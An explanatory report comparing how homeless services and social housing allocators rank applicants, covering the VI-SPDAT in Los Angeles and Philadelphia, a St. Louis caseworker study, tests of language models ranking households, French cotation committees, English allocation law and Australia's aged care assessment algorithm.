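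The score also predicted later harm poorly in Allegheny's comparison. In Los Angeles, The Markup found that Black and Latino people received lower priority scores. A committee of the city's homelessness agency had reported in 2018 that Black clients received permanent supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups, though they returned to homelessness much more often. The two findings cover different periods. If both are right, something between the questionnaire and housing placement may have offset the lower scores, possibly the decisions of the staff who matched people to homes.

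Some of the blame belongs to the agencies that adopted the tool. Its creators have said repeatedly that they did not intend it for matching people to housing. Coda Story reports that it was supposed to start a conversation between a homeless person and a caseworker, but that city administrators skipped the conversation because a survey was easier than following up.

In December 2020, OrgCode itself called for new approaches, as Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*. The questionnaire nevertheless remained in use. Santa Clara County's versions for single adults, families and young people were updated in June 2025, according to Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals*.

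### Los Angeles changes the tool and the agency

Each of Los Angeles County's eight service areas used to have a few matchers. Caseworkers gave clients the questionnaire and collected documents. A matcher then chose a client for each vacancy based on the score, the caseworker's information and the building's eligibility rules.

Johnston and colleagues report that the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint agency of the city and the county, stopped ranking people by their VI-SPDAT scores and began using the score only as an eligibility factor. If a person with an 8 and a person with a 15 both qualify, the choice between them has to be based on something other than the score. In July 2024 LAHSA also centralised the matching for permanent supportive housing, which local matchers had done until then.

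*Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), which announces staff training in April 2026, also describes a change of questionnaire: a 19-item tool replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults. The LA HAT still measures how vulnerable a person is to harm while homeless, and staff can still use the result to help choose a type of housing. A shorter and better questionnaire may measure vulnerability more accurately but, like Allegheny's score, it does not show who would benefit most from a home.

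LAHSA is now losing control of the system. The county had already withdrawn more than $300 million a year from LAHSA when the federal housing department suspended the agency in June 2026, citing audits and press coverage of mismanagement and conflicts of interest. LAHSA sued, and a judge put the suspension on hold. The board that oversees the region's federal homelessness money then invited other agencies to bid for LAHSA's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A.'s homeless authority is put on notice it will have to compete* (2026). On 16 November the judge approved a settlement under which the county's homelessness department will take over coordinated entry and the client database by the end of December 2027, according to Random Lengths News' *LA County Housing Department Takes Lead on Los Angeles Homelessness Response* (2026).

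The city will control who gets places in its own shelters and housing. Mayor Karen Bass said that the city could at last house people from its own streets instead of people from other cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. city and county fend off a court battle over homeless services* (2026). If the city applies this preference strictly, it will become an eligibility rule, and a homeless woman a mile outside the city limits could lose access to those places whatever her score. Accountability will also be harder to trace for a while, because someone who complains in 2028 about a match from 2025 will be dealing with a department that did not make it.

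### What caseworkers do before and after the score

Pelle Tracey, a former case manager, spent hundreds of hours at a soup kitchen and outreach centre in Philadelphia between 2022 and 2024. Tracey also interviewed 75 workers, volunteers and people with experience of homelessness, and describes the findings in *Housing for the Homeless Shouldn't Be a Competition*, published in The Philadelphia Citizen.

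Philadelphia hides how its scoring works so that people can't game it, so clients have to guess. Some exaggerate, and others conceal an addiction because they fear it will disqualify them, although it is the kind of vulnerability the assessment is meant to identify. The way a worker asks therefore matters a great deal. A client will probably answer differently if he knows the worker, or if she first explains that an addiction won't count against him, than if a stranger reads the form aloud.

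Where and when workers assess people also matters. The city has begun a pilot in which mobile assessors complete the questionnaire at places such as soup kitchens, which gives people who avoid shelters a better chance of getting a score.

A client must then prove how long he has been homeless. "You've got to have a record of being homeless," a 25-year-old called Leon told Tracey. The city's database records shelter stays, but not every shelter takes part. People who sleep outside, like Leon, depend on regular contact with outreach workers for that record, so they have to be in the right place when a worker comes by. An outreach worker who logs each meeting with the same man strengthens his case for housing, even if she doesn't think of it that way. If she changes her route, he may drop in priority even though his circumstances haven't changed.

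Caseworkers' work continues after a client is scored. In Los Angeles, a client may need a social security card, other papers and a caseworker who replies in time before a match can go through. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that a client's contact person changes often, and two said that some clients get lucky with a better caseworker. Staff in Philadelphia have less discretion at this stage because the system mechanically matches high scorers to openings, even when the programme suits them badly.

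It is hard to say whether these practices count as discretion, advocacy or manipulation. For example, a man might tell a shelter worker that he doesn't use drugs and score 7, then score 8 when an outreach worker repeats the questionnaire a month later. The outreach worker may have won his trust and got a more truthful answer. She may have told him beforehand which answers earn points and let him decide how to respond. Or she may have recorded a "yes" that she didn't believe.

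Getting a truer answer from a client is good assessment, and pressing him to mention everything that might count is advocacy. A caseworker who ticks a box she believes to be false is manipulating the assessment, even if she is right that he needs the home. None of these is discretion, because the rules give her no say over who gets housing. Coaching is harder to classify, because it helps him tell the truth if he had been hiding something but otherwise helps him lie.

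In every version, the file shows an 8, a date and a worker's name. A matcher or an auditor could not tell the versions apart without talking to the man or the worker, and the person he overtakes on the list would never learn of it.

Nobody knows how common false answers are. Three of the 13 policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed thought that scores were inflated, and one spoke of "fluffed up" answers, but these were impressions. Two of the policymakers also said that politicians intervene for individual clients, and one said that staff then had to comply, whatever the client's score.

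In *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*, Soonavala and Tracey (2025) argue for a human check on such systems. Tracey's proposals for Philadelphia suggest one form this could take. Clients and front-line workers could describe hardships that the form misses in their own words, and both could have more say in the match. This would move some of the workers' influence from the answers on the form, where nobody can see it, to a written statement that a reviewer can question.

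### St. Louis caseworkers without a formula

Between 2007 and 2014, caseworkers in St. Louis, Missouri, had no formula for deciding what kind of help each household should get. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) used the records of 12,715 households from this period to find out how the caseworkers had decided. They focused on emergency shelter, which 4,441 households received, and transitional housing, a longer and more intensive programme, which 2,451 received.

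A short decision tree, which is a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions such as whether the head of the household is under 23, can represent a rule of thumb. Such trees predicted who got transitional housing with an AUC of 0.87 and who got emergency shelter with an AUC of 0.76 (0.5 would be chance). One rule predicted transitional housing for men with a monthly income of $666.50 or less who were either young or had called the homelessness hotline before. A more complex model, which combined many trees, reached 0.94 for transitional housing and 0.95 for emergency shelter. The caseworkers' decisions were therefore highly predictable, even though nobody had given them a formula.

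Pokharel and colleagues call this consistency and think it should ease worries about arbitrary treatment. It does rule out pure whim, but officers can all be unfair in the same way, and the rules of thumb put men ahead of women for the better programme. The researchers suggest the men may have had more health and addiction problems.

The next step was to look at departures from the simple rules, which the study treats as discretion. The trees were wrong about 3,065 of 12,546 households, nearly a quarter. In 688 of these cases the tree predicted emergency shelter but the caseworker gave transitional housing, and in 749 the reverse happened. For each household, the researchers estimated the benefit of transitional housing as

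benefit = P(return to homelessness after shelter) − P(return to homelessness after transitional housing).

If a family had a 50 per cent chance of returning after shelter and a 30 per cent chance after transitional housing, for example, the benefit would be 20 percentage points. The researchers then drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from all the households that the tree would have sent to shelter. The 688 whom caseworkers had moved up stood to gain more than the random groups. The caseworkers did not have these predictions, so they seem to have recognised from experience who would do well.

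The evidence that caseworkers judged well covers only their decisions to give more help, not their decisions to move 749 households down. Skilled caseworkers should have picked households that would lose less than average, and the data don't show that they did. Pokharel and colleagues present this result more favourably, stressing that these households did not lose significantly more than randomly chosen ones would have.

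The departures have other possible explanations. The complex model predicted most decisions well, so many of them must have followed a pattern that a four-question tree is too short to capture. That pattern could reflect a caseworker's insight or a building that accepts only certain households. The benefits are estimates from another model, and they could be wrong if caseworkers acted on facts missing from the database.

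Households in both groups were less vulnerable than a random selection would have been, according to a score the researchers built to imitate the VI-SPDAT. Caseworkers mostly kept to the usual decision for the most vulnerable people and used their discretion with others. A department that wants fewer people to return to homelessness would approve of the 688 upgrades, but an auditor enforcing the federal rule that the most vulnerable come first might object to many of them. Pokharel and colleagues note that agencies face both demands, since federal guidelines favour vulnerable people while funders judge agencies by how many people they get out of homelessness.

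The case for a standard score is partly that the earlier system was harder to use and less fair. Before coordinated entry, a homeless person in Philadelphia had to apply to nonprofits one by one and join several waiting lists, and a nonprofit could more easily reserve places for clients it already knew. A city administrator told Tracey that the new arrangement was "immensely more supportive and fair". A common score also lets staff with little training assess people quickly, and a client can understand a cut-off more easily than a caseworker's hunch. Critics can use the scores too. The Markup could compare them by race because Los Angeles had scored people on the same scale.

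The St. Louis study gives good reason to let caseworkers depart from a score, especially to offer more help. It gives much weaker support for abolishing the score, because it can't show what happened to people whom no agency took on.

### A matching algorithm for Los Angeles

Tang and colleagues propose replacing the VI-SPDAT's cut-offs with an algorithm that uses past records to estimate each client's chance of leaving homelessness with services only, with rapid rehousing and with permanent supportive housing. From each estimate, it subtracts an amount that reflects how much other clients could have gained from the same place. The client joins the queue for the option with the highest result, and each queue serves people in order of arrival.

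The invented figures below, in percentage points, show the calculation.

| Client | Services only (price 0) | Rapid rehousing (price 10) | Supportive housing (price 30) | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 − 0 = 50 | 65 − 10 = 55 | 75 − 30 = 45 | Rapid rehousing |
| Second | 20 − 0 = 20 | 35 − 10 = 25 | 70 − 30 = 40 | Supportive housing |

Supportive housing would give the first client his best chance, 75 per cent, but he would do nearly as well with the cheaper option, and the second client needs the scarce place more. Using past records from Los Angeles, Tang and colleagues estimate that the algorithm would raise the rate of exits from homelessness by 5.16 per cent, or about 500 more people a year. Nobody has tried the policy on new clients.

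Johnston and colleagues showed the proposal to 13 people who help set LAHSA's policies, in interviews of 60 to 75 minutes. Ten had mixed feelings about AI matching beforehand. Afterwards, four were more positive and nobody was more negative, though one remained opposed. They liked the prospect of relieving overworked staff, and most wanted a human to stay involved. However, the study's setup favoured the proposal, because LAHSA helped recruit the interviewees, an AI researcher presented the benefits, and two of the algorithm's designers, Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos, also worked on the study.

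The interviewees called the client database "horrible" and "really crappy". It may record only that someone has a disability, while a caseworker would know whether he has schizophrenia or a prosthetic leg. It often lacks follow-up data on whether a placement worked, which the algorithm has to learn from. The interviewees also disagreed about fairness. One version of the algorithm gives each racial group supportive housing at the same rate, and another gives each group the same rate of exit from homelessness. One policy is very unlikely to achieve both.

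One policymaker warned that busy case managers may treat a suggestion as a rule. A case manager would then be formally responsible for a choice she no longer really makes, as happened in the Dutch student grants office. The queues would let her tell a client his place in line, which some interviewees welcomed, though others worried about making promises in such a complicated system. She would still find it hard to explain why he was in that queue, because the answer depends on a price set by other people's needs.

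### Language models and the same decisions

A caseworker might also ask a chatbot whom to put first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested how large language models would handle such a request. In one task, eight models chose which of two households should get transitional housing, using ten pairs that 458 members of the public had judged in an earlier experiment. Given only the households' details, the models favoured the household in greater need in some pairs and the one more likely to succeed in others, much as the public had.

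The other task used real assessments from St. Louis between 2021 and 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The models compared households two at a time, making about 21,000 comparisons for the single adults. The researchers combined the results into a ranking that placed a household higher if it beat others that won often. They then repeated the whole process.

A reliable model's two rankings would nearly match, with a correlation close to 1. For single adults, the correlation was 0.25 for a Llama model and 0.48 for a DeepSeek model. For young people, DeepSeek's two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). An agency could hardly defend a refusal if running the same software again would have ranked the applicant near the top.

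The rankings also had almost no correlation with VI-SPDAT scores (−0.20 to 0.22). This is weaker evidence against the models, since the VI-SPDAT is a doubtful measure of need. Both models were small ones from 2024 that the researchers could run on their own machines to keep the data confidential, so the results provide little evidence about how the far more capable models of late 2026 would perform. An agency would need to repeat the test on the model its staff use.

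The study's most useful result for accountability is that the old VI-SPDAT scores were hardly better than chance at predicting which families and young people got intensive help. The AUCs were 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, compared with 0.69 for single adults. Pokharel and colleagues point out that much depends on which homes are free at the time. Still, if a family in St. Louis had asked why it had not been housed, a caseworker who simply read out its score would have misled it.

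### What scarcity does to a priority score

A score matters more when there are few homes. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two ways of using categories of need. Under a strict hierarchy, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. If homes run out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of getting one. Under a weighted scheme, each category gets a fixed share of the homes.

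In a hypothetical city, 100 homeless people are split evenly between groups X and Y. The hierarchy's top category contains 18 people from X and 2 from Y, and everyone else is in the second category.

| Homes available | X housed | Y housed | Gap in percentage points | X's chance compared with Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 16 | 9 times |
| 20 | 36% | 4% | 32 | 9 times |
| 60 | 68% | 52% | 16 | 1.3 times |

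The gap in percentage points is the same with 10 homes as with 60, but a member of Y would see the two cases very differently. Moon and Guha argue that policymakers tend to notice the percentage-point gap, while people waiting for housing feel the difference between the two cases.

The paper's illustration uses shelter figures from a large North American city in October 2024 and assumes that families get absolute priority over single adults. Refugees are more likely to be in families. If only 5 per cent of the shelter population could get housing, 5.5 per cent of refugees would receive it, compared with 4.4 per cent of others. This is a gap of about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee's chance 26 per cent higher. Giving families a 70 per cent share instead of absolute priority would cut the relative difference to 13 per cent.

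In Moon and Guha's example, the ratio stays flat once only families are getting homes, however few homes remain, so "explosive" is too strong a word for the disparities they describe under a hierarchy. As in the invented city, the size of the ratio depends on who is in the top category. Scarcity removes the homes that would have gone to people further down the list and made the outcome more even. Any bias in the score then matters more, because the highest scores may alone determine who gets a home.

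If the invented city used weighting to give half of its 20 homes to each category, X's chance would fall to 26 per cent and Y's would rise to 14 per cent. But 10 of the 20 people in greatest need would go without a home, whereas the hierarchy would have housed them all. Tracey suggests a similar compromise for Philadelphia, with some places allocated by vulnerability and others by length of homelessness or by lottery. This would help people whose needs the questionnaire misses, but some people whose needs it correctly identifies would lose places.

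King County, Washington, adopted new priority standards in 2022. Alex Ebrahimi, an official there, told PubliCola that prioritisation in its present form would be unnecessary if there were enough housing (*New Standards for Housing Homeless, Aimed at Addressing Racial Bias*, 2022). Until there is, a caseworker who helps one client get a home reduces other people's chances of getting one. Suppose that in the invented city with 10 homes, a patient second interview moves one man into the top category. His chance of a home rises from zero to 48 per cent, while the chance for each of the 20 people already in that category falls from 50 to 48 per cent. He may well deserve the place, but the other 20 will not know that their chances have fallen.

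## Points systems for social housing in France and England

Social landlords in France and England also have far too few homes, but they rank applicants with points systems or priority bands instead of predictions. In France, the score is advice to a committee, which may choose someone else. An English council must follow its published scheme when it allocates a home, so an officer can choose a different family only if a clause in the scheme allows it.

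### Who sets the points in France

France had 2.4 million applications for social housing at the start of 2023 and made about 418,000 allocations a year, according to the Ministère du Logement's *Les missions des commissions d'attribution des logements* (2023). The national regulator ANCOLS (2025) reports that the number of applications that led to a home fell from 448,000 in 2019 to 384,000 in 2024. Paris had one allocation for every 21 applications in 2024, according to *Les attributions de logement social en 2024 à Paris*, a summary by DRIHL, the state's regional housing directorate.

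A 2018 French law required more than 400 territories to score social housing applicants, a system known as *cotation*. Paris had already scored applicants since 2014, according to the Ville de Paris' *Adoption du Plan Partenarial de Gestion de la Demande de Logement Social* (2023). Outside Paris, an intercommunal authority, which groups neighbouring communes, usually draws up the points table with the communes, landlords, the state and housing charities. The prefect, the state's local representative, can ask for changes before the authority adopts the table, according to the Ministère du Logement's *La cotation des demandes de logement social* (2023).

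These authorities have a good deal of freedom. *La cotation de la demande de logement social en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2026), a study by Agam, Marseille's planning agency, compares 18 local points tables in south-east France. Each table must include 17 national criteria, such as homelessness, domestic violence and overcrowding with a child. Authorities can add any of 38 optional criteria and up to ten of their own.

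One national criterion is DALO, the enforceable right to housing, a status that a mediation commission grants to badly housed people. It earns 50 to 150 points in the 18 tables, while living or working locally can earn 50 to 310 in total. In Nice, local ties can bring three times as many points as DALO, even though DALO households are supposed to come first nationally. Under the housing code, the lack of a local tie can't by itself justify refusing someone a suitable home. But the code doesn't stop an authority from giving so many points for local ties that outsiders rarely come near the top. State officials noticed this and, in several places, refused to let authorities use all four optional local criteria together.

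Authorities can also take points away. Seventeen of the 18 do so when an applicant turns down a suitable home without good reason, and four do so for aggressive behaviour towards staff. In some places the penalty is 100 points. An officer who only prepares the file can therefore take as many points from a family as DALO status would give it, by recording a refusal as unjustified or a conversation as aggressive.

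### One household's score in Lyon

The numbers are smaller in Lyon. *La grille primo-demandeur 2023* (Grand Lyon, 2026) is the metropolitan authority's table for people who are not yet social tenants. In an invented example that uses this table, a mother shares an overcrowded flat with her ten-year-old son. She applied 26 months ago, and her income is in the lowest quarter among applicants.

| Circumstance | Points |
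|---|---|
| Overcrowding with at least one child under 18 | 15 |
| 24 to 35 months since applying | 10 |
| Lives in the commune | 5 |
| Lone parent | 5 |
| Income in the lowest quarter | 2 |
| Total | 37 |

In ten months her total will rise to 42, because a wait of 36 months earns 15 points instead of 10. If she is still waiting when her son turns 18, she will lose the 15 points for overcrowding, even though the flat will be the same size.

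A homeless man who applied 19 months ago, has an equally low income and can't show a tie to the commune gets 30 points for having no home, 2 for his wait and 2 for his income. His total of 34 puts him behind her. If the mediation commission grants him DALO status, he gets another 30 points, and if the two awards can be combined, he easily overtakes her. His rank therefore depends heavily on whether somebody helps him apply to the commission. A housing officer who never mentions it to him may affect his case more than anyone who later votes on it, even without making a decision about it.

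The mother has a right to know most of this. Under the *Décret n° 2019-1378 du 17 décembre 2019* (Journal officiel, 2019), applicants learn the criteria and weights, their own score, how other people's scores for a similar home are distributed, the usual wait, and the consequences of refusing an offer. In the ministry's guide, the distribution means the highest, lowest and median scores. If the median is 30, she knows she is in the upper half, but not whether 50 or 5,000 households are ahead of her. She can still find out far more than a client in Philadelphia or Pittsburgh can.

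Applicants in the south-east have made little use of this information. Agam found that some authorities were still testing their tables and had not shown them to applicants. A published score can also change without any action by the applicant. When Paris introduced a new table on 10 January 2024, the city told applicants that their scores had changed even if their situation had not.

### How three names reach the committee

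A score affects the outcome only if someone looks at it when choosing candidates. The state, local councils, Action Logement (which houses private-sector employees) and others have the right to nominate people for a share of the homes. They or the landlord normally put forward at least three candidates for each vacancy, and the landlord's allocation committee chooses among them. The three-candidate minimum does not apply to DALO households or to homes with too few candidates.

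Methods of choosing the three applicants vary a lot. Before Paris introduced its current points table, the five files with the most points went to a city committee, which kept three, according to a leaflet from the Ville de Paris (2021). In the 17th arrondissement, majority and opposition councillors sit on the nominating committee with voluntary associations and social services, according to Mairie du 17e's *Commission de désignation dans les logements du 17e arrondissement* (2025). For homes reserved for state employees in the Paris region, DRIHL uses a separate score and nominates the three eligible applicants with the highest totals. This is close to the automatic nomination that the ministry's guide rules out for the ordinary score, although a committee still ranks the three.

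In the south-east, the score has much less influence at this stage. Agam reports that nominating bodies mostly choose as they did before the reform. They filter the list by location and size of home, then look for households that fit the vacancy, even if others have more points. They handle emergencies such as domestic violence outside the scoring. Landlords already used priorities similar to those in the score before the reform, so their choices may broadly agree with it even when nobody consults it.

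The three files can also contain mistakes. Some landlords check every circumstance that earned points, others check only the top-ranked candidate's papers, and most check only the compulsory documents and otherwise trust what the applicant declared. A candidate who forgot to declare a disability might otherwise have ranked first, but a landlord who checks only the top-ranked candidate's file will not discover the omission.

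### What the committee may do with the score

The committee has nine voting members. Six represent the landlord, and one of these six speaks for its tenants. The other three are the prefect, the president of the intercommunal authority and the mayor of the commune where the home is. The mayor has the casting vote. The landlord's staff prepare the files, but no single officer makes the decision.

The committee may depart from the order of scores. Under the 2019 decree, the score is an aid to decision, both for nominating candidates and for allocating homes. Caen la mer (2024), the authority for the Caen area, tells applicants that the file with the most points will not automatically get the home. GrandAngoulême (2024) gives two possible reasons for choosing a lower-scored household: social mix, and a home that does not suit the higher-scored household. Suitability is easy to check, but social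 mix is harder because one committee member may cite it to bring working families into a poor estate and another to keep poor families out of a comfortable one.

In the south-east, members often look at the scores only after they have discussed and ranked the candidates. They rely mainly on social reports about each household. Landlords told Agam that the score helps most when votes are tied or profiles are very close, and that it sometimes helps justify a choice to the commune.

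The committee can give the home to one candidate, rank the candidates so that the second gets it if the first declines, or allocate it on condition that the candidate supplies a missing document. It can also refuse a candidate, or reject an application that fails the legal conditions. It must give reasons when it refuses. The ministry's guide doesn't require it to explain separately why it passed over a candidate with a higher score, so a refusal letter that cites the size of the flat may satisfy the rule without mentioning points.

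The Sophia Antipolis authority, near Nice, requires communes to justify themselves to a joint committee when they propose candidates for its reserved homes in an order different from the scores. In Ivry-sur-Seine, in the Paris suburbs, a committee can award 15 extra points to a case that the ordinary rules treat badly, if one of the organisations involved submits a report. The applicant can't start this procedure. Unlike an unexplained vote, both arrangements leave a record of who asked for an exception and why.

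In Aix-Marseille, households that a committee ranked second or third for a home they didn't get can earn 50 points as compensation, under a criterion named after Raymond Poulidor, the cyclist famous for finishing second.

A refused candidate can ask the landlord to reconsider or challenge the refusal in the administrative court, which examines whether the decision was lawful. A household with DALO status that gets no suitable offer in time can instead ask the court to order the state to house it. The court can then hold the state responsible for the lack of a home without proof that a particular committee made a mistake.

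Most applicants are never considered by a committee, so they never receive a refusal they could challenge. If committees considered three different households for each of the 418,000 yearly allocations, they would consider about 1.25 million households, roughly half the number of applications on file. The true number must be lower, because some homes have fewer candidates and some households are considered several times. The other applicants receive a score but no committee decision, so they are given no reasons for not being housed.

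Bias can enter before the committee meets. The economic research institute OFCE (2023) found that applicants' chances of success rise with income up to a certain level, the opposite of what one would expect from social housing. It attributes this partly to the rents of the available homes and partly to the practices of the people who allocate them. It also found that some poor applicants lose out both at nomination and in the committee. Lyon's two points for a very low income are a weak remedy, especially if nominators don't read the score.

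### The English scheme and the duty to follow it

English law leaves much less room for this kind of choice. Under Part 6 of the Housing Act 1996, every local housing authority must have a scheme that sets out its priorities and procedure for allocating homes, including who decides. The authority must publish a summary of the scheme and may allocate homes only in accordance with it. These rules cover the authority's own homes and its nominations to housing associations.

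The Act requires the scheme to give "reasonable preference" to five groups, but does not prescribe a points table. The groups are: people who are homeless; people to whom a council owes certain homelessness duties; people in insanitary, overcrowded or otherwise unsatisfactory housing; people who need to move on medical or welfare grounds; and people who need to move to a particular part of the district to avoid hardship. Councils may give extra preference to people in these groups who have urgent needs. They may also consider local connection, money and past behaviour when ranking people within the groups.

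Many councils use bands instead of points and advertise their vacancies. Applicants bid for the homes they want, and each home goes to the bidder in the highest band. If several bidders are in that band, it usually goes to the one who has waited longest. Since the Localism Act 2011, councils have had broad power to decide who may join the list. The two-year residence rule that excluded household E in the invented town would typically be a qualification rule made under this power.

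An applicant can ask how the council is likely to treat her application and how long she is likely to wait for a suitable home. She can also ask what facts the council has relied on, and request a review of any decision about those facts or about whether she qualifies. The council must tell her the result of the review and the grounds for it. Household E could use these rights to get the mistyped year corrected. Household D, whose illness is missing from its file, could find out that the council had recorded no medical need and send the doctor's letter.

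The review would not help an applicant if the council has her facts right but she thinks the scheme gives them too little weight. She also has no general right of appeal to the county court against an allocation, so she would have to seek judicial review, in which the High Court considers whether the council acted lawfully.

### How far a court will examine the ranking

*R (Ahmad) v Newham London Borough Council* (2009) shows that a judge is unlikely to do much about the weights. Newham, in east London, let most of its advertised homes to whichever bidder in its priority group had waited longest, and made separate arrangements for a small number of the most urgent cases. It also set aside up to 5 per cent of lettings for existing tenants who wanted to move but were not in any of the preference groups.

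Mr Ahmad, an applicant in the priority group, objected that the scheme did too little to distinguish moderate from severe need. A family with several serious problems could lose out to a family with only one because the second family had applied earlier. The lower courts found the scheme unlawful.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, unanimously reversed them. Under the Act, a council has to prefer the five groups to other people, but since a change in 2002 it can choose whether to give additional preference within them. The judges did not think it irrational to rank by waiting time, which is simple to apply and easy for applicants to understand. A finer measure of need would cost more to run and would produce disputes. The small quota for transfers was also lawful, partly because a tenant who moves frees another home.

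Baroness Hale, one of the judges, pointed out that a court hears from the applicant but not from the families who would wait longer if he won. Lord Neuberger accepted that courts should step in when a scheme breaks the Act or is plainly irrational, but thought they should otherwise stay out of decisions about priorities.

The judges' caution is sensible, since a judge who moved Mr Ahmad up the list could not have known whom she was moving down. But it leaves people who object to the weights with little legal protection. A council can defend a crude ranking in court without showing that it helps those in greatest need. The main place to raise that complaint is the elected council that adopted the scheme, and people on a waiting list are seldom a large or well-organised part of its electorate.

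### When an officer wants to make an exception

English administrative law has a general rule against fettering discretion, which means that an official with a legal power to choose may not follow a policy so rigidly that she refuses to consider an unusual case. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a government department paid grants for industrial equipment but refused them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and allowed departments to adopt even very precise policies if they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

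The duty in Part 6 seems to conflict with the fettering rule. Under that rule, the officer in the invented town should probably keep an open mind about the threats against household C. But if she gives C the flat ahead of B, she allocates a home outside the scheme, which the Act forbids.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to because they apply mainly at different times. Councillors have wide discretion when they write the scheme. After they adopt it, the officer can depart from the usual order only where the scheme allows, and the fettering rule governs how she uses any discretion the scheme gives her. Many councils therefore let a senior officer or a panel award extra priority in exceptional circumstances. Under such a clause she could put C first, and she would be wrong to reject C's request without reading it because the table doesn't mention violence.

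It is difficult to decide how wide to make the clause. If it covers only a few listed emergencies, it will exclude the next unforeseen case. If it allows any exception the director thinks fit, applicants can't predict how the council will treat them, and the published order loses much of its value. A clause that requires written reasons and names the decision-maker is a reasonable compromise, and it resembles Ivry's 15 points.

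A tenancy granted in breach of a council's allocation scheme is not necessarily invalid. In *Birmingham City Council v Qasim* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that tenancies were valid although a council employee had granted them outside the scheme. B might therefore prove that the officer acted unlawfully and still not get the flat.

### A committee or an officer

France and England also differ in who can be asked to justify a choice. In France, a refused candidate receives reasons from a committee with nine votes. If the mayor objected to her because she came from elsewhere and the landlord's staff worried about her rent, the letter may still give only the flat's size as a reason. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, because a court can annul the committee's decision without learning who persuaded whom.

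An English council can more easily trace a decision to an individual lettings officer. Managers can see who accepted a document, who offered the home and whether the scheme supported the offer. In court, though, the council is the defendant and answers for the officer's actions. If she followed the scheme correctly, the councillors who adopted it are responsible for defending the result.

A committee has advantages when a decision calls for judgement. Its members know different things about a building or a family, and one member can't easily give a flat to a friend if the others have to agree. But that protection depends on who the members are, and landlords have a majority on French committees. Landlords want tenants who will pay the rent, which may explain part of what OFCE found.

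France and England have nearly opposite rules on local politicians' role in allocating social housing. In France, the mayor has a seat on the committee that allocates homes, and the casting vote. In England, regulations from 1997 bar a councillor from taking part in an allocation decision if the home, or the applicant's present home, is in the ward she represents. The French rule makes an elected official, whom voters can remove, answerable for the decision, but the English rule protects applicants better, because voters can't see individual allocations and a mayor is more likely to hear from residents than from outsiders who need to move in.

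A small panel with a duty to give reasons is probably better than a lone officer for a case like C's. A named officer is better for checking a date or adding up points, because a committee of nine is unlikely to check the arithmetic when each member can assume that somebody else has done it.

### How often people follow the ranking

Little evidence exists on whether the French score changes who gets a home. Agam interviewed five state offices, five landlords and two intercommunal authorities, which reported no significant effect on allocations. They also said that the committee's first choice rarely differs from the candidate with the highest score. These are the impressions of people who run the system, and Agam interviewed no applicants.

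Even if they are right, the agreement covers only the last step, when the committee chooses among the nominated candidates. A committee that drew lots among three candidates would choose the one with the highest score a third of the time. Even if a committee always chose the highest scorer, its choices would not show how the thousands of households that nominators left out had ranked. Finding out whether the ranking governs allocations would require comparing each successful household with everyone who was eligible for that home on that day.

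Nice found that 19 per cent of its highest-scored applicants have DALO status, compared with 2 per cent of all applicants. The points therefore pick out the intended applicants, though the figures don't show whether those applicants were housed. The 2019 decree requires every authority to plan periodic evaluations, but Agam found few shared indicators for measuring the effect on access to housing, and only two authorities in the region had about two years' experience.

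No published national study appears to have counted how often councils in England follow their own order. The legal duty makes departures riskier than in France, but it doesn't prove they are rare. A council that advertises its homes could do the count fairly easily, since its system already holds the bids, bands and waiting times. It would also need to record why it skipped a bidder, because a list of lettings doesn't distinguish a family that has moved away from one that an officer wrongly passed over.

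## Australia's aged care assessment: officers who cannot change the result

An English council can write a clause into its housing scheme that lets a senior officer make exceptions, but the Australian government left almost no room for exceptions when it redesigned home care for older people. Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much subsidised home help applicants get and how high their priority is. The officer who signs the decision cannot change either result. The software is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that an assessor fills in during an interview.

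The tool is used for Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as cleaning, meals and therapy so that people can stay out of nursing homes. One algorithm places each applicant in one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits for the money. Unlike a housing list, the tool doesn't match people to particular vacancies.

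### What one level is worth

The yearly budgets below, in Australian dollars, apply from 1 July 2026 and come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026).

| Level | Yearly budget | Step up from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | |
| 2 | $16,451 | $5,441 |
| 3 | $22,537 | $6,086 |
| 4 | $30,469 | $7,932 |
| 5 | $40,730 | $10,261 |
| 6 | $49,365 | $8,635 |
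| 7 | $59,660 | $10,295 |
| 8 | $80,137 | $20,477 |

A person the algorithm places one level too low therefore loses between $5,441 and $20,477 a year. The loss is smallest in dollars at the bottom of the scale, but it is the largest share of the budget, since a person at level 1 who should be at level 2 loses a third of the money she should receive.

The priority category can matter just as much. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of reporting by the broadcaster ABC. Figures from earlier in the year showed that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting.

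### From the interview to a funding level

The interview can take up to three hours for applicants with complex needs, and assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. Officials gave these figures to a Senate inquiry in April 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The questionnaire contains 11 established clinical scales, including tests of mobility, memory and depression, and the assessor uses each scale only if the person meets its criteria.

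According to internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the algorithm then sets the funding level in three layers. The first identifies what the person can do for themselves. The second accounts for how well their needs are already met. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

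Suppose two women both need help to shower. The first layer treats them the same. If one has less unmet need because her daughter lives with her and helps every morning, the second layer distinguishes between them. The third layer could then change either woman's result if she has a further complication.

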